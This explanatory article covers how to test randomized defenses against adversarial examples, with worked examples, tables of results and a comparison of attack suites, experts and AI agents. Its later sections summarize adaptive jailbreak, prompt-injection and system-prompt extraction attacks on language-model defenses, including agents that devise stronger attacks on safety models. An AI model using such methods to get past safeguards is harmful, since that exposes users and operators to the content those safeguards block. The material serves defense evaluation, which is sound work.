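Long runs of plain PGD are a good first test, and may be enough for a mildly random defense. If accuracy stays high or the loss fluctuates, the tester should average over more samples. Mixup Inference needs less extra averaging than you might expect from a random defense, because it already averages over many blends. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that they had not needed EOT, apparently because they used the term only for averaging over several runs of the whole defense.

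Recent papers show why the tester should vary both the number of samples per step and the number of steps. *DRIFT* (2025) attacked a randomized defense with 5, 10 and 20 samples per step. Going from 5 to 20 lowered robust accuracy by about 19 points at 8/255, and 6.3 of those points came from the increase from 10 to 20, so even 20 samples may have been too few. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) varied the number of steps against another randomized defense. Accuracy fell from 79.8% at 10 steps to 76.5% at 50 and 76.1% at 100, which suggests that 100 steps were nearly enough. But each step used only five samples, and the *DRIFT* result is a reason to try more.

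### 6. Score the result over fresh random draws

A randomized classifier sometimes makes mistakes on harmless images. Suppose it mislabels a particular clean image in 2% of runs. If an attack checks the label after each of 50 steps and stops at the first error, it will report success with probability

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

even if the perturbation has no effect at all. One unlucky draw is enough.

Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, dealt with this by using 15 draws to look for errors and counting an error only if it persisted with 150. They had seen many images whose label varied with about 10 draws but was consistently correct with about 150. Their check is fair if the deployed defense will use 150 draws. If it uses 15, the tester should score it with 15, repeat the classification many times and report the average accuracy. When choosing between several perturbations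 for an image, the tester should use separate draws for the choice and the final score, because the chosen perturbation may have done best by chance.

An attacker who can retry benefits from these same unlucky draws. If the classifier is right with probability p on each attempt, it is right N times in a row with probability p^N. In the example above, the classifier is right on one attempt with probability 98%, but on 50 attempts in a row with probability only 36%. A version with fixed draws gives the same answer every time, so repeating the query doesn't help the attacker.

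Lucas and colleagues measured this effect on CIFAR-10 with randomized smoothing, a defense that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Against an attacker who kept resubmitting an ordinary test image, the random version did worse than one with fixed noise, even with 100 copies per vote. Fixing the noise gives the attacker an unchanging model to attack, but in their PGD tests the two versions were about equally robust once each used at least five copies. They recommend avoiding randomness where possible and testing a fixed version of any defense that uses it.

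A simple control is to resubmit unaltered images as many times as the attacked ones. If the defense misclassifies them nearly as often, the perturbation doesn't cause most of the errors.

### 7. Compare with the base model and the oblivious attack

The final comparison should test the model with and without the defense, using the same images and budget and the strongest attack found for each. Adding a defense can make a model less robust. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the adversarially trained version of ME-Net to 32% robust accuracy, while the same type of network with adversarial training alone kept over 40%.

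Results from an oblivious attack are still useful as a sanity check. An adaptive attack that does little better than an oblivious one probably needs more work, as the original test of Mixup Inference showed. The tester should also compare the two attacks image by image. If the oblivious attack reliably fools the defense on an image where the adaptive attack fails, the defense counts as broken on that image, and the adaptive attack can be improved.

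### Why a model that copes with randomness loses the protection

Gao and colleagues suggest why so many randomized defenses end up about as robust as their base model. Random changes make a classifier less accurate, so designers train it on randomly changed images and average its answers. As the classifier learns to ignore the changes, they also interfere less with an attack.

Their example uses points on a line. Two equally common classes are centered at −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier looks only at a point's sign. The attacker can move each point by ε = 0.5. Gao and colleagues measure the share of correctly classified points that stay correct under attack. Without a defense, this is

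Φ(0.5)/Φ(1) = 0.691/0.841 ≈ 82.2%

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

The defense adds random noise with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of σ = 1. The class centers move to 0 and 2, and the standard deviation grows to √2. The classifier still divides the classes at 0, so it now gets half of the lower class wrong. The share that stays correct becomes

[Φ(−0.5/√2) + Φ(1.5/√2)] / [Φ(0) + Φ(2/√2)] ≈ 85.7%

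Retraining moves the dividing line to 1, midway between the new centers, and gives Φ(0.5/√2)/Φ(1/√2) ≈ 83.9%. A majority vote over many draws cancels the noise and restores the original classifier.

| Classifier | Correct before attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct points that stay correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random noise added | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
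| Retrained on noisy points | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Retrained, with majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The third column follows from the same formulas and matches the usual definition of robust accuracy, which the noise never improves. The noise raises the last column only because it makes the classifier misclassify many points before the attack begins.

Gao and colleagues proved the trade-off for this simple setting and then observed it in real networks by testing a defense that applies several random transformations to each image. Training the network on transformed images raised its clean accuracy above 90%, but attacks then succeeded almost every time.

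These experiments did not include Mixup Inference, so applying their result to it is an inference. Its base models train on blended images and it averages over many random draws, much like the retraining and voting in the example. That would leave little protection, which is consistent with the results of the adaptive attack. The match isn't exact, because mixup training teaches a network to report both images in a blend, not to ignore one of them. Still, MI-OL shows a similar pattern. It gets fewer answers right than the base model before an attack, but a slightly larger share of them stay right under attack.

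Diffusion purification is a partial exception so far. Liu and colleagues still measured 56.0% robust accuracy for DiffPure under a 20-step attack with ten samples per step. Without DiffPure, the ordinary classifier it protects would have almost none. Twenty steps is a short attack, so the true figure may be lower.

### Warning signs

Many faulty evaluations contain visible evidence of the fault. Sabre, a defense that processes images before classifying them, appeared at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) reduced Sabre's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% by changing one line of the evaluation code. The original line replaced Sabre's useful gradients with the shortcut from step 4, which assumes that processing leaves the image unchanged. Sabre's designers released three more versions, and Carlini broke each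 with a similarly small change. Against the last version, PGD raised accuracy to 100%, and reversing the direction of its steps lowered accuracy to 4%.

The original paper also reported more than 60% accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.5, half the pixel range. Carlini explained in a blog post, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, that this is impossible because an attacker with that budget can turn every image into the same solid gray square. No classifier can then exceed 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes.

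| Warning sign | Likely problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is higher under attack than without one | The gradients point the wrong way | Sabre on speech commands: 83.6% clean, 95.7% under 20-step PGD |
| One attack step works better than many | The gradients are misleading | Sabre on speech commands: 91.2% after one step, 95.7% after 20 |
| Accuracy is above chance at a budget of 0.5 | The attack is faulty | Sabre on MNIST: over 60% |
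| The attack fails with fixed randomness | The attack is faulty, or some randomness remains | DiffPure in the test by Lucas and colleagues: 67% |
| Accuracy is still falling at the largest setting | The attack is too short or uses too few samples | *DRIFT*: down 6.3 points from 10 to 20 samples |
| Unaltered images fail when resubmitted | Unlucky draws look like successful attacks | The generative classifier in step 3: 5–10% of attempts |
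| The adaptive attack barely beats the oblivious one | The attack doesn't suit the defense | Mixup Inference: about 57% and 63% |

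## Choosing the attacker: standard attack suites, human experts and AI agents

The test procedure does not specify who should design the attack. A tester can run a ready-made suite of attacks, or ask a human expert or an AI agent to build an attack for the specific defense. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that a person has to design it, based on evidence from thirteen defenses, including Mixup Inference.

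### Thirteen defenses

"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" took its thirteen defenses from papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences, because acceptance meant that independent reviewers had considered the work interesting and sound. Each defense had to illustrate a clear idea. If two rested on the same idea or seemed likely to fail in the same way, the paper included only one. It reports the results for every defense it selected, so none that survived were left out.

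The new attacks substantially weakened every defense, though some kept part of their robustness. One of these trains a separate detector for each class on adversarial examples. Its designers seemed to have done everything right, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to withstand their attacks. The attacks reduced the robust accuracy of one version from 30% to 11% and of another from 55% to 37%. The designers of twelve of the thirteen defenses replied and confirmed the results.

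Almost all the original papers had included an adaptive attack, whereas hardly any did in 2017. But many designers had taken an attack that broke an earlier defense and not adapted it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues grouped what worked better into six themes, with the number of defenses that illustrate each one in brackets.

- Attack the full defense, including any processing of the image before classification (7). This is the only theme that Mixup Inference illustrates.
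- Find the one or two components that a complicated defense depends on, and target those (6).
- Choose a goal that is easy to optimize, such as one particular wrong label instead of any wrong label (6).
- Use a loss for which a higher value always means a stronger attack (5).
- Try different search methods and settings, including methods that don't use gradients (5).
- If the defense includes adversarial training, use a strong adaptive attack during training too (3).

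Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defenses. They also argued informally that for any given attack, it is possible to build a weak defense that stops it.

The thirteen defenses are not a random sample, so they don't show how often defenses fail in general. The team left out defenses that rely mostly on adversarial training. These usually leave the classification step unchanged, so a standard attack is normally enough to test them.

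### Whether a standard suite is enough

Two of the three NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Tramèr and colleagues questioned the claim about automation. They pointed to AutoAttack, a suite that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein had released earlier in 2020. It runs four attacks in turn and needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, the third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without gradients. One reviewer asked why such gradient-free attacks couldn't break all thirteen defenses. The other noted that tuning PGD had been enough to break many of the defenses and asked how many needed a careful adaptive attack. This reviewer also objected that the techniques were not new.

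Tramèr and colleagues replied that AutoAttack's results supported their case. Against k-Winners Take All, a defense that keeps only the largest activations in each layer, AutoAttack left 19% accuracy and their own attack left 0%. Five of the thirteen defenses detect attacks, and the hard part of attacking a detector is finding a suitable loss, which AutoAttack doesn't supply. AutoAttack also doesn't fit the speech recognition defense. Tramèr and colleagues considered their lack of new techniques a strength, because it meant that the defenses' designers had the right tools and used them badly. Both reviewers wrote that the reply had dealt with most or all of their concerns.

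The second reviewer still had a point. One of the thirteen defenses, Ensemble Diversity, illustrates only the theme about search methods and settings, and a self-adjusting suite is meant to solve that kind of problem. The reply also shows only that AutoAttack was not enough, not that no automatic method could be enough.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) were cautious about what AutoAttack could measure. In *RobustBench*, they presented a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under the suite. When they reran Square Attack on k-Winners Take All with 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell from AutoAttack's 18.5% to 7.4%. This simple change removed more than half of the remaining accuracy, but someone had to notice that it was needed. To help with this, AutoAttack now flags results that look unreliable, for example when an attack that doesn't use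 gradients does better than those that do.

The leaderboard doesn't accept classifiers that make random choices. Their gradients are noisy, which averaging doesn't always overcome, and Croce and colleagues point out that such a classifier may label the same image differently each time, which changes even the definition of robust accuracy. They preferred reliable rankings to a leaderboard open to every defense, and promised to lift the rule if a reliable standard test appears. Mixup Inference therefore couldn't enter however well it performed, so its absence isn't evidence against it.

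Anyone can run AutoAttack on a randomized defense, but the result can overstate the defense's robustness. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, built a classifier that picks one of three models at random for each prediction. Each model has a small denoising network in front, trained in a way that masks gradients, so they no longer point toward nearby adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, the classifier kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 18.2% under an adaptive attack. AutoAttack prints a warning when it detects randomness and suggests a special version for randomized defenses, but Boytsov and colleagues found the warning easy to miss. The special version also contains only gradient attacks, which masked gradients can defeat.

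### When the expert makes the mistake

An expert's attack can also contain an error that makes a defense look weaker than it is. In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defense called "ensemble everything everywhere", which gives a network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines the predictions of several of the network's layers. That November, a group that included Carlini and Tramèr reported an attack that reduced the defense's accuracy to nearly zero.

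Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that a coding error let the attack exceed its budget of 8/255. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and the code measured each round's change from the previous round's result instead of from the original image, so the total change could grow by 8/255 per round. In Fort's replication it reached about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three. After 20 rounds it could reach 160/255, more than half the pixel range, so no classifier could have passed the test, just as with Sabre at a budget of 0.5. The attackers acknowledged the error in December 2024.

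They then corrected the attack and worked with a second group that had been testing the same defense. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) reports the following accuracies at the proper budget.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
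| PGD on a simplified version, with the images then used on the real defense | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The simplified version takes a plain average of the layers' predictions. The real defense combines them with a more complicated rule that masks gradients, so attacking the simplified version avoids the masking. This is the second theme in the list above. A standard suite would not have identified which component to replace.

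Fort, one of the defense's designers, had two objections to calling it broken. The first attack had used a quick demonstration model, and a stronger model kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 in a preliminary test at the proper budget. Fort also argued that some successful attacks shouldn't count because they change what people see. At a lecture, Fort showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of labels. Most people chose the same wrong labels as the classifier, such as "road" for a house. Two images are too few to show how often this happens, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations looked like anything recognizable.

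Zhang and colleagues' 13.8% is compatible with Fort's 20%. The 13.8% comes from 100 test images, so its standard error is about 3.4 points, and Fort's figure is for a stronger model. Fort was right that the defense keeps some robustness, but the corrected attack still shows that the original evaluation greatly overstated how much. Even Fort's 20% is less than half of the 48% first claimed for CIFAR-100.

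Two checks would have caught the errors on both sides. The first, which Zhang and colleagues now use, is to save the adversarial images to disk and test them against the original defense and data with a separate script. The second is a script that compares each image with its original to see whether the attack exceeded its budget.

The other check, which Zimmermann and colleagues devised, finds attacks that are too weak. The tester retrains the classifier's last layer so that every test image has an adversarial example within the budget, and then runs the attack. If the attack misses any of these examples, it is too weak. The attack from the defense's original evaluation passed this check only 60% of the time.

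### AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that can read files, write and run code, and try again when something fails. Unlike AutoAttack, it can study a defense and write an attack for it. Tramèr and colleagues had ruled out any automated tool, however sophisticated, but their evidence concerned a fixed attack suite.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI agents can break defenses. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of published defenses, mostly in the messy code that researchers release, and 24 simplified versions from a course on testing defenses. The agent receives the code, a budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images that fool the defense. An attack succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half of what it was on the unaltered images. The final version of the paper (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) added a newer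 model and a combination of several agents.

| Attacker | Success on teaching versions | Success on research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The difference between the columns comes mostly from handling code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defenses to run in the required form, obtained gradients for 22, made a one-step attack work on 13 and broke 11. Agents sometimes failed at the first stage on randomized defenses they had reproduced correctly, because the outputs varied from run to run and the agents treated this as a mistake of their own. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow library.

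The benchmark's success criterion would also give the wrong result in a case like Mixup Inference. Because the base model was already fairly robust, the successful attack left MI-OL with just over half of its clean accuracy, and the benchmark would have counted the attack as a failure.

These scores are out of date. The benchmark's public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in 2025. Agents in late 2026 can probably do much better. The closest recent evidence concerns attacks on language models. *Claudini* (2026) gave coding agents a library of more than 30 existing attack methods and let them develop new ones within a fixed computing budget. The agents' methods outperformed all the existing ones. Against one safety model, the best new method succeeded on up to 80% of a set of dangerous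 requests, compared with less than 50% for the existing methods, according to the conference abstract.

The researchers now regard surviving attacks of this kind as the minimum for any new defense, though not as a full evaluation. This contradicts the 2020 claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated. The attacks are also cheap, at between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense for each attempt in *AutoAdvExBench*. For a new randomized defense, a sensible order would be to run AutoAttack as a baseline, then have an agent write a tailored attack, and then ask an expert who didn't build the defense to examine whatever both attacks failed to break.

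### The same mistake with language models

The weakness in the first tests of Mixup Inference reappeared in work on language models. Defenses for these models try to stop jailbreaks, in which users get a model to produce harmful content, and prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that designers usually tested such defenses with a fixed list of old attacks or with general-purpose methods not adapted to the defense. Nasr and colleagues considered this worse than the practice in image-classifier research a decade earlier.

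*The Attacker Moves Second* bypassed all 12 defenses it tested, most with a success rate above 90%. Most of the defenses had originally reported rates near zero. Against two defenses that work by changing the prompt, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time and adaptive attacks more than 95%. The tests differed from one defense to another, so the rates can't be used to rank the defenses.

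The best attacker also differs between image models and language models. Simple algorithms such as PGD break image defenses far more effectively than people could by hand. Nasr and colleagues found that skilled people still did better than algorithms against language models. They ran a contest with more than 500 participants. *Claudini* compared its agents with earlier algorithms, so it doesn't settle whether agents now do better than people.

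A year later, testing was still uneven. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes adaptive testing of defenses for web-browsing agents as limited in scope. The evaluation of one such defense did not consider attacks tailored to it.

*APEX* (2026) reports a 0% attack success rate on two benchmarks for a defense for AI agents, but the defense's designers ran the tests themselves. They also tried an adaptive attack on a third benchmark, but left it out of their reported adaptive tests because it did little better than the original attacks and so put little pressure on the defense. They acknowledged that a broader evaluation would need more effective attacks.

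*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested nine setups, one of them undefended, in which a model had to protect secrets in its instructions. The attacker was another language model that revised its attacks over as many as 500 rounds. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. The only setups that did not leak used an output filter, a separate program that blocks any reply containing text from the instructions. The team reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although the six runs of 5,000 that they describe would total 30,000.

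A filter can be expected to do better, since persuasion doesn't change a fixed rule. But most of the team works for Swept AI, a company that sells tools for checking such defenses, and the paper recommends them. The scoring is a bigger problem. Deep and colleagues counted a leak only when a reply contained a secret, the model's assigned name or a run of words from the instructions, which is almost the same check that the filter makes. If a reply gave away a secret in altered form, both the filter and the scoring could miss it. A better test would check whether the attacker had learned the secret in any form.
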